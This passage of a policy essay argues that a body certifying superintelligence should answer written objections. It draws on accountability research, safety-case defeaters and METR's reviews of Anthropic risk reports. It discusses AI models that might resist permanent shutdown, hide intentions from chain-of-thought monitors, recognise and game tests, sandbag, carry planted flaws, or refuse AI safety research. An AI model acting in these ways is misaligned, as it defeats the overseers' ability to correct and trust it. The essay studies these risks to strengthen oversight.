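|---|---|---|
| No one | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| A person of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People who expected to talk with someone whose views they didn't know thought in more complex ways than people who expected to talk with no one, but only if they had not yet taken a position. If they had already taken one, expecting the conversation made their thinking simpler. Tetlock and colleagues interpret the more complex thinking as self-criticism, in which people look for objections to their own view before anyone else raises them, and the simpler thinking as bolstering, in which people collect reasons why they are right.

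The published test statistics imply that the differences were roughly 0.9 and 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment, though they look small on a seven-point scale. Taking a position did no measurable harm on its own, since people who expected no conversation scored about the same whether or not they had taken one. Thinking became simpler only when people had taken a position and also expected to defend it. A certifying body's staff would be in that situation if their duty to respond began after the body had announced its conclusion.

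The scores measure how many sides of a question people considered, not whether they reached the right answer. Even the best group averaged only 2.05, about halfway to recognising two competing considerations. The engineer's objection to the Lantern tests has a correct answer, and a reader could consider many sides of the objection and still not find that answer.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the wider research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*. They concluded that people are most likely to criticise their own thinking when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, cares more about how people decide than what they decide, and has a legitimate reason to ask.

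Without those conditions, accountability can make judgment worse. A chapter from the National Academies cites experiments in which accountable people made better-calibrated probability estimates and paid more attention to evidence against their own hypothesis. In others it cites, they became more defensive, put more money into failing projects because they had already spent so much, and gave more weight to weak evidence and to arguments that only looked plausible.

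The finding on weak evidence suggests that accountable people find it harder to ignore uninformative details. If so, when a body has to deal with thousands of comments, the trivial objections could distort its staff's judgment of the serious ones, besides taking up their time. It would help if the people who judged the engineer's objection did not also have to answer the trivial ones.

### Hearing objections before drafting a certificate

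In the five-step version of the duty, the staff answer objections only after publishing a proposed certificate. The Tetlock experiment suggests that this is close to the worst order, because the staff would be defending a position they had already announced. They would also be far more committed to it than someone who has just marked a few rating scales, since they might have worked on the certificate for years and told ministers to expect it.

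Insecurity would probably make this worse. Tetlock and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Fox and Staw, in which decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. A certifying body whose funding depended on a successful certificate would be in a similar position.

The body could instead publish the developer's safety case without recommending anything, invite objections to it and answer them before drafting a certificate. Objectors need a definite conclusion to attack, and the safety case already contains one. If the body later produced new evidence and had to take a second round of objections, people who had not helped draft the certificate should answer them.

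The duty should also be in force before the body sees any evidence. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of this research, describes an experiment by Tetlock with material from a murder trial. Accountability made people process the evidence more carefully only if they knew, before seeing it, that they would be held accountable. If a legislature added the duty after the body had spent a year studying the developer's test results, it might bring little benefit.

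The audience's views matter too. Among participants who wrote their thoughts before rating the policies, those who expected to face a liberal averaged 5.48 on a scale where higher numbers were more liberal, those who expected to face a conservative averaged 4.36, and those who expected to face no one averaged 4.80. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock described "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards their audience's opinion and return to their own once the audience has gone.

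A certifying body would usually know what its most powerful audience wanted. If the government that appointed its members had announced that superintelligence would cure cancer, the members could easily adjust their conclusions to suit the government. One way to reduce this is to choose the outside checkers by lot from a large pool of qualified people after the body has finished writing its answers. The members would still know what the government wanted, but they could not tailor their answers to particular checkers.

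### Whether having to give reasons changes the decision

Thinking more carefully is useful to a certifying body only if it leads to better decisions. In *Bureaucratic Reasoning*, the legal scholar Edward Stiglitz describes how he tested this for officials who must give public reasons. Some participants in his experiments had a duty to look after other people's interests and could abuse it. Requiring them to give reasons strongly reduced the abuse, but mainly when someone else would review whether the reasons were reasonable.

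Stiglitz included this work in his 2022 book *The Reasoning State*. Stack reviewed the book in *Putting Agency Reason-Giving to the Test* and also singled out the finding that people's decisions followed the legal requirements more closely when they knew that someone would review their reasons. This supports having the answers checked by someone outside the certifying body who has more power than the IPCC's review editors.

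The experiments are less relevant to honest mistakes. Someone who abuses a position of trust usually knows it, and having to explain the decision makes the abuse harder to hide. A certifier who sincerely believed that Lantern was safe would have nothing to hide, so the threat of review might not change the decision.

Outside the laboratory, Stiglitz (2025), in *Empty Reasons?*, studied a US government rule that made contracting officials give reasons when they awarded certain contracts without competition. The rule applied only to contracts above a set value, so he could compare how decisions changed above and below that value. In the earlier working paper, Stiglitz (2022) found that the rule substantially increased the chance that officials opened a contract to competition, which was the law's main aim. The rule also seemed to reduce the number of contracts that agencies awarded.

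This is better evidence than a laboratory task, because the officials were spending real money. But they had to give reasons for only one of their two options, and some may have held a competition just to avoid the paperwork, so the rule could have worked without improving anyone's reasoning. That explanation also fits the fall in the number of contracts.

A legislature could use the same effect deliberately. If the certifying body had to answer every significant objection before approving a project, but could refuse one with a short statement, refusal would be the easier choice. This would be unfair to a developer whose system was safe, but it is probably still the right incentive given the harm a wrong approval could do. The certificate would become better evidence of safety only if the staff found objections to dangerous projects harder to answer than objections to safe ones. That is a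 reasonable hope, but the procurement study didn't test it.

### Refuting an objection or only mentioning it

Persuasion research has the longest record on how audiences react to answered objections. In a typical experiment, some people read a message that argues for one side only, and others read a version that also discusses the opposing arguments. The researchers then measure both groups' attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

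A message's persuasiveness depends partly on whether it refutes the opposing arguments or only mentions them. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) reports a 1999 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, by the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe. Compared with messages that ignored the opposing arguments, messages that refuted them were more persuasive on average (a correlation of 0.08 across 42 studies), and messages that mentioned them without refuting them were less persuasive (−0.05 across 65 studies).

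Both effects are small. A correlation of 0.08 is roughly the difference between persuading 54 people in 100 and persuading 46, while −0.05 is about five fewer in every 100. The ranking seems to hold across different messages. Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990), in *Testing a model of message sidedness*, tested 17 messages and also found refutation most persuasive, silence second and bare mention last.

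A later and larger review, *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021), is consistent with this finding, even though it reports an average correlation of −0.002 between discussing both sides and persuading people, across 107 comparisons involving 20,111 people. Its data come from the 1999 meta-analysis and combine both kinds of two-sided message, so the gain in persuasion from refuting objections and the loss from only mentioning them nearly cancel out.

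Their more important finding is that the results vary widely. They calculated that the result of a new, similar study would probably fall between −0.277 and 0.273. Part of that spread comes from combining messages that refute objections with messages that only mention them. Still, the range included both positive and negative values for 28 of the 30 message design choices they examined, so a certifying body can't count on any particular style of reply to increase trust.

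In most of these experiments, the person trying to persuade also chose which opposing arguments to discuss. A certifying body would have to answer objections chosen by its critics, which is much harder. The advantage of 0.08 might therefore shrink when the critics are good, though it might grow if readers gave the body credit for facing its strongest opponents.

The small penalty for leaving an objection unrefuted would fall on the most honest answers. If the certifying body conceded that it couldn't rule out the engineer's concern, a hurried reader might see only that the body had raised a doubt and failed to settle it. So the body's press office would have a reason to ask for a more confident answer than the evidence supports.

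### Being heard, and seeing experts disagree

People also respond to the procedure itself. In a 1990 experiment, Lind, Kanfer and Earley gave 179 undergraduates a task with a work target. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure as the fairest, but those who spoke too late to influence the target still rated the procedure as fairer than those who never spoke.

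Like the research on reasoning, this favours hearing objections before the decision. It also suggests that if a certifying body made up its mind in private, then held a comment period, thanked everyone and issued the certificate it had always planned to issue, people would probably think it fairer than if it had held no comment period.

Bies, in *Beyond 'Voice'*, cites evidence that people judge a procedure as fairer when the decision-maker justifies the decision, whether or not they had a chance to speak. In *Reasoning Dividends*, a chapter of *The Reasoning State*, Stiglitz (2022) tried to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the decision by showing decisions from his earlier experiments to the people they affected and to outsiders. Both the decision and the procedure around it increased trust.

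The effect of the decision is encouraging because it means observers partly notice when a decision has improved. The effect of the procedure is more worrying. If people trust a certificate more because it comes with a thousand published answers, they may give some of that trust to one whose answers are poor.

Publishing objections also lets the public see that experts disagree. In an American survey experiment, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) found that even modest dissent among scientists lowered support for environmental policy. If the same happened with a superintelligence certificate, a few published objections from well-known scientists could reduce public confidence more than hundreds of good replies could restore it.

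In climate policy, this reaction is usually seen as a problem because a small minority of scientists can weaken support for protecting people. For a certificate, it would often be useful because people who became more doubtful after seeing experts disagree would be less willing to lift the prohibition.

The public could still overreact. Readers might not be able to tell whether an objection comes from one dissenter or half the field, and a project's opponents could recruit a few scientists to make a sound certificate look disputed. A vote of outside specialists, like the one the NRC could have held on John Ma's objection, would show readers how much support each objection had. AI safety specialists have no consensus as settled as the one on the causes of climate change, so the public might react more strongly to their disagreements, or hardly at all.

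### Persuasive answers that are wrong

A refutation can persuade people whether or not it is correct. Suppose, using the average result from the persuasion experiments, that 54 readers in 100 accept a certificate with confident replies and 46 accept one without them. If the replies are equally fluent for safe and dangerous systems, the same 54 readers accept both certificates. An observer then can't infer from their acceptance whether a system is safe, even though the replies have led more readers to accept the certificate.

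*Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* reports that strong arguments gain a larger advantage over weak ones when people examine a message carefully. O'Keefe and Hoeken put the average correlation between argument strength and persuasiveness at 0.19, based on 13 comparisons. That is roughly equivalent to strong arguments convincing 60 readers in 100 and weak ones convincing 40, so a reader's agreement would multiply the odds that an argument was strong by only 60/40, or 1.5.

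Even that is probably too generous, because researchers have often classified arguments as strong or weak by first testing which ones people found convincing, which makes the result partly circular. A false reply about the inner workings of an AI system could easily count as strong by that method. Very few readers could repeat the analysis behind such a reply, and a language model could write one in seconds.

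The engineer who raised an objection is much better placed than most readers to notice when a reply fails to address it. The certifying body should therefore ask every objector whether the reply resolved the objection, and publish the response beside it. Some objectors would never be satisfied, and some might have financial reasons to say they weren't. But a certificate with 400 replies, 380 of which satisfied the objectors, would deserve more trust than one with 400 equally polished replies that satisfied none of them.

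The body shouldn't use public trust to measure how well it answers objections. Staff who had to raise an approval rating would learn to write reassuring replies. A better measure would be how often specialists who did not work on the certificate find mistakes in a random sample of the replies.

### From the laboratory to a certificate

Professionals do not always behave like the participants in laboratory experiments. In *Do the Right Thing*, account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. A certifying body would also contain people from different professions who answered to different superiors, so this result may be a better guide to its behaviour than the Tetlock experiment.

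A certifier also faces much higher stakes than the participants in these studies, none of whom could cause a disaster by giving a bad answer. Fear of causing one might make a certifier much more careful than any experimenter could, but years of political pressure might make a certifier more defensive than someone preparing for one recorded conversation. The experiments can't show which effect would be larger.

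An official can be made careful by being judged on the results of a decision or on how they reached it. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments that favour judging the process, but notes blind spots in that research. For a superintelligence certificate the choice is mostly theoretical, because the process is nearly all that anyone could check in advance, and by the time anyone could judge the result, it might be too late to hold the certifier to account.

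Researchers could afford to run an experiment much closer to the real task. They could write a set of realistic safety cases and hide a serious flaw in some of them, such as the time stamp in the Lantern tests. They would then ask qualified reviewers to approve or reject the cases, and require a randomly chosen half to answer written objections first. Some objections would identify the real flaw and others would be wrong.

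Suppose reviewers normally approve 30% of flawed cases. If requiring them to answer objections cut this to 10%, the experiment would need about 62 reviewers in each group, each judging one flawed case, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the requirement cut approvals only to 25%, the experiment would need about 1,250 reviewers in each group, which may be more qualified people than the field could spare. The reviewers should also judge sound cases, because otherwise a requirement that made them reject everything would look successful.

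The researchers could then show the written answers to members of the public and measure whether correct answers gained more trust than incorrect ones. They could also vary when the reviewers saw the objections, to test whether seeing them before taking a position helps. The researchers could only hide flaws that people already know how to create, so reviewers who did well in the experiment could still miss a flaw that only a more capable system would produce.

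## Written objections and replies in frontier AI safety reviews

Safety engineers already have a method for recording objections within the safety case itself instead of in a separate file of comments. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. AI companies have begun to publish similar arguments about their own models, and outside reviewers have objected to parts of them in writing, but no law required the companies to answer.

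### Doubts inside a safety case

A safety case divides a broad claim into narrower ones and supports the narrowest with evidence. A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt any part of it. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason a claim might be false, and an undermining defeater is a reason evidence might be unreliable. An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the reasoning, which means the claim could be false even if the evidence is sound.

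In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein propose a theory of confidence in which engineers list the reasons a claim might be false and try to eliminate them one at a time, instead of accumulating evidence that it is true. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, describes confidence as "absence of doubt", which increases as engineers eliminate doubts. On this view, thousands of successful tests add little if they all rule out the same fault. But nobody can know whether the list of doubts is complete. A team that has eliminated nine doubts out of ten has not shown that its system is 90% likely to be safe, because the remaining doubt may matter more than the other nine and others may be missing from the list.

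Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed a more rigorous kind of safety case in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Engineers must explain in ordinary language why the system has the properties they claim, search systematically for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong), and build countercases against their own argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to frontier AI. The team must either refute each defeater with evidence or accept it as a residual doubt. The safety case is incomplete and does not support its main claim until every defeater has been handled in one of these ways.

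Suppose Lantern's developer claims that the system shuts down whenever its operators tell it to. The evidence is a log of 600 shutdown commands given during ordinary work, all of which Lantern obeyed. The assessors record two defeaters:

1. Lantern's own software writes the log, so the log could show a shutdown that never happened. This is an undermining defeater. The team checks an electricity meter that Lantern cannot alter and finds that the power fell within seconds of every command. It marks the defeater as refuted and attaches the readings.
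2. The operators always restarted Lantern within an hour, so it lost very little by obeying. A system that wanted to keep running might obey those commands and resist a permanent shutdown. This is an undercutting defeater. The team has no test in which it can be sure that Lantern expects a shutdown to be permanent, so it accepts the defeater as a residual doubt.

The team then has to narrow its main claim to shutdowns that Lantern expects to be temporary. Readers can see that this narrower claim leaves out the situation in which people would most need Lantern to obey.

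Someone could also challenge the first refutation by pointing out that the meter covers only one building and Lantern might have been running in another. That objection would be a defeater of the team's answer, and the team would have to address it too. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (2024) explains how to record several levels of doubt like this so that later developers and assessors can follow the discussion.

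| | Safety case | Public comments on a US rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who raises doubts | Mostly the developer's engineers and the assessors | Anyone |
| Who closes them | Usually the same people | The agency, and a court if someone sues |
| What happens if a significant doubt gets no answer | The case is incomplete | A court may send the rule back |
| What stays visible | Each doubt, next to the step it attacks, to whoever may read the case | Comments and replies, usually in a separate public file |

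Safety cases have a stricter rule about answering objections than the one courts apply to agencies. A court would probably let an agency ignore a philosopher's objection that a system more intelligent than its operators will eventually escape any control. Under Assurance 2.0, the team making the safety case would have to refute the objection or record it as a doubt they could not remove.

But the team largely chooses its own critics. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which presumably include doubts that a team lists because it can easily refute them. It recommends recording the reasoning, assumptions and possible severity for each defeater, especially when the team dismisses one. Many teams don't write their doubts down at all. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that engineers often deal with defeaters only implicitly, because questioning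 an argument is a normal part of their work.

A certifying body could combine the two systems by entering every significant outside objection in the safety case as a defeater. An objection to the whole approach would go next to the main claim. This solves the problem IPCC reviewers had when they could comment only on a page and line. The objector should confirm that the wording is accurate, and someone who did not build the case should decide whether a residual doubt is acceptable.

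### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

The fullest published exchanges about a developer's safety argument are between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 28 October 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic released it with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

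METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) graded each disagreement as minor, significant or critical, where critical meant likely to change the report's main conclusion. That standard resembles the American test for a significant comment, with the useful difference that the critics graded their own objections.

An earlier draft of METR's review contained 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version contained 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR also added some new issues, so it must have removed at least 11 of the original 23. Anthropic had revised its report to address many of them.

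One exchange uncovered a mistake. Developers monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down without giving them up. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. If METR had been allowed only one round of questions, Anthropic's first answer would probably have stood.

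METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but had three significant unresolved objections when it published its review. One was that the model might recognise a test without writing anything about it, so its good behaviour in tests was weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed. This is nearly the same objection the engineer made about Lantern. Anthropic published METR's review unchanged, but it does not seem to have published a reply to each of the remaining objections. METR decided when Anthropic had resolved an objection, but it had no power over what the company did with the model.

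### The same objection in 2026

METR reviewed a second sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in early 2026. It sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report six days later. METR then published reviews of both versions. METR (2026) recommended that readers use the earlier review, because it covers the report as METR first received it. The later review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), includes an appendix listing the two significant and six minor issues that METR dropped after the revision. This is a good practice for a certifying body to copy, because readers of a review that listed only the remaining disagreements would not learn which objections had succeeded.

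Some of the answers stayed private, and METR marked those issues as "resolved by private correspondence". For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did, and METR asked why. Anthropic explained the cause privately and METR withdrew the objection, so the public knows that METR accepted the explanation but not what it was.

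METR revealed more about another private answer, which concerned Anthropic's tests of whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments, so an answer to one objection can give reviewers reason to raise others.

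The objection that models might recognise tests also came up again. In October, METR had recommended checking whether models could tell tests from real use. Anthropic argued in the report that generating new test scenarios for every run had largely dealt with the risk. METR replied that a model could probably tell that new scenarios were artificial too, and again rated the issue significant. It recorded its view as "uncertain" on the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests. Opus 4.6 had already been publicly released when METR published this second warning.

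### A survey of sixteen employees

METR's third review was about whether Opus 4.6 could automate research and development, which might speed up AI progress dangerously. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objected that the most reassuring answer available to the 16 employees was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 could have chosen it while believing that the chance was 49%. Five had initially chosen a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

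One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) noted in its summary that Anthropic had counted the missing response as negative, and expected the company to correct the report. METR had also missed the mistake in March, when it wrote that all five had changed their answers. It found the error only after Anthropic shared more details of the follow-up, so a reviewer who had seen only the published summary could not have caught it.

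METR concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported the model automating an important field of research. A US court reviewing an agency's decision could not have relied on outside evidence in this way, because the Chenery rule requires it to judge the decision on the reasons the agency gave. The court's approach is better for a superintelligence certificate, because the outside evidence that reassured METR came partly from releasing the model and seeing what happened.

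Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews but did not use it. METR says it wants future agreements to allow companies only to redact sensitive information. Participants in the multi-company pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) already had no right to approve the industry-wide publication, although METR cautions that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

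### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic has since added outside review to its voluntary written rules. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It must obtain an external review only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research, as the policy defines it, and the public version omits so much that readers could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. People within Anthropic's governance structure decide whether a report meets these conditions.

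The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in Anthropic's governance, can also demand a review. Anthropic gave it that power in April 2026, along with the power to approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company. They receive a nearly unredacted report and publish their findings, and the policy restricts them only from disclosing confidential information.

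The policy requires the objections to be public but does not require Anthropic to answer them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. They consider outside comments if any are available, but under the current timetable the reviewers may not receive the report until those two have approved it. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before its board considers the report. That would help, but a review should come before the executives commit themselves, for the reason Tetlock's experiment suggests.

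Anthropic published another Risk Report on 14 August 2026 and raised its estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not asked for an external review of the report. Such a review seems especially warranted when the risk estimate rises, and he thought the trust should at least request one next time.

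GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomed Risk Reports as a source of transparency but noted that they still depend largely on what the company reports about itself. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry go further than its policy. It thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate. No such third party judges Anthropic's reports today, and the verifiers under California's SB 813 will not have to answer outside objections.

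### Dissent in the international reports

The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, assesses the science of AI without certifying any particular system. Its second edition came out in February 2026. Experts nominated by governments and international organisations comment on the drafts, but the writers keep full discretion over the content. The report describes many disagreements among researchers. Unlike the IPCC, however, the writers do not seem to publish the reviewers' comments with a reply to each one, so a reader cannot tell which objections they rejected or why.

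The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and produce an annual summary of the evidence. The panel's founding resolution gives outside scientists no right to a published answer to their objections, and it appoints nobody to judge whether the panel has treated a dissenting view fairly.

Neither arrangement is unreasonable for a general survey of research. But a certifying body that had to show "broad scientific consensus" would probably want to cite these reports. It could not learn from a statement that experts disagree how many of them dissent or whether anyone has answered their best argument.

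### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Most possible objectors will never see all the evidence for a frontier model's safety. Companies withhold some of it to protect trade secrets and some because it could help people misuse the model. Anthropic planned to show some external reviewers the redacted passages of its report on the model Mythos Preview and ask whether the redactions were appropriate.

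Written objections and replies can work well for a document that already exists. The 2026 sabotage report had five redactions, and METR judged that publishing the passages would have done Anthropic some harm while telling the public little more about the risk. Evidence that nobody has written down is harder to review. According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had left its bioweapon filters off for contractors' chats for eleven months. An outsider who did not know about the gap could not have objected to it.

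In 2025, METR tried to find unknown problems of this kind by asking Anthropic to confirm or deny a checklist of assumptions. One assumption was that nobody had seen the model deliberately perform badly in tests. Another was that Anthropic had not withheld anything a researcher would consider essential for assessing the model's dangerous abilities. METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers.

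Interviewing employees is a good idea, but METR had managed only one interview when it published. Suppose one employee in ten knew that an answer was false and would admit it. A single interview with a randomly chosen employee would miss the problem 90% of the time, and METR would need 22 interviews for a 90% chance of finding it. METR also couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist or directly verify the company's estimates of the computing power used for its models.

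Employees are better placed to notice what is missing from the Risk Report. Anthropic promises in its policy to show the unredacted report to at least 200 of them, and it lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously. It does not promise to publish their technical objections the way the NRC published John Ma's.

A certifying body should keep a public list of the objections it answered in secret. Each entry could give the objection's subject, the kind of evidence that settled it, and the names of two cleared reviewers from different organisations who agreed with the answer. Readers would still have to trust the reviewers, but they could see how much of the certificate depended on that trust.

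### Objections that only an argument can answer

Other objections would remain even if everyone could see all the evidence. The most important is that tests on today's systems, or on a new system in a laboratory, may reveal very little about how a far more capable system will behave once it has real power. No experiment can settle this in advance, because the experiment would be one of the tests in dispute.

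More tests do not remove the doubt, as a simple calculation shows. Let *d* be the probability that behaviour in tests is a poor guide to behaviour in real use, and let *q* be the probability that the system is dangerous if so. The total risk is then at least

*d* × *q*

If *d* is 10% and *q* is 20%, the risk is at least 2%. Raising the number of successful shutdown tests from 600 to 60,000 would lower the statistical upper limit on the rate of ignored commands from 0.5% to 0.005%, but the risk would still be at least 2%. Only a better argument that tests predict real behaviour could reduce *d*.

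Researchers can partly reply by turning some of the argument into predictions that could prove wrong. METR recommended that Anthropic predict a model's performance before measuring it and set aside some alignment tests that nobody may use while improving the model. A long run of correct predictions across several generations of models would be a fair reason to lower *d*, but it would not rule out a sudden change at a level of ability that no earlier model had reached.

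Auditors can also be tested. Anthropic cited experiments in which researchers deliberately trained a model to have a hidden flaw and then checked whether auditors could find it. The auditors succeeded, but METR was not very impressed, because the flaw was broad and easy to trigger and METR was worried about subtler or rarer ones. Harder versions of these experiments would be valuable, even though they could not cover unknown kinds of flaw.

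A third reply is to limit what the certificate covers. Anthropic states which future models its sabotage assessments apply to and lists the assumptions behind that judgment. If a later model violates one, the company has to reconsider whether the assessment applies. This is a sensible way to handle gradual improvements, but a superintelligence would be far outside any range already tested.

METR could accept these gaps in 2025 and 2026 because the models had limited abilities and because it could draw on experience with models already in use. In March it acknowledged that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been public for weeks without a major incident. Someone certifying the first superintelligence would not have either reason to accept such gaps.

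The certifying body would therefore have to answer the objection by explaining why the system's behaviour should stay the same as its power grows, or record it as a residual doubt. Recording it would satisfy the rule that every defeater needs a response. But a residual doubt is acceptable only if the main claim is still justified despite it, and the claim that a superintelligence is controllable is not justified if there is serious doubt about whether it will obey once it no longer has to. The law should require the body to refuse the certificate in that case, however many other objections it has answered.
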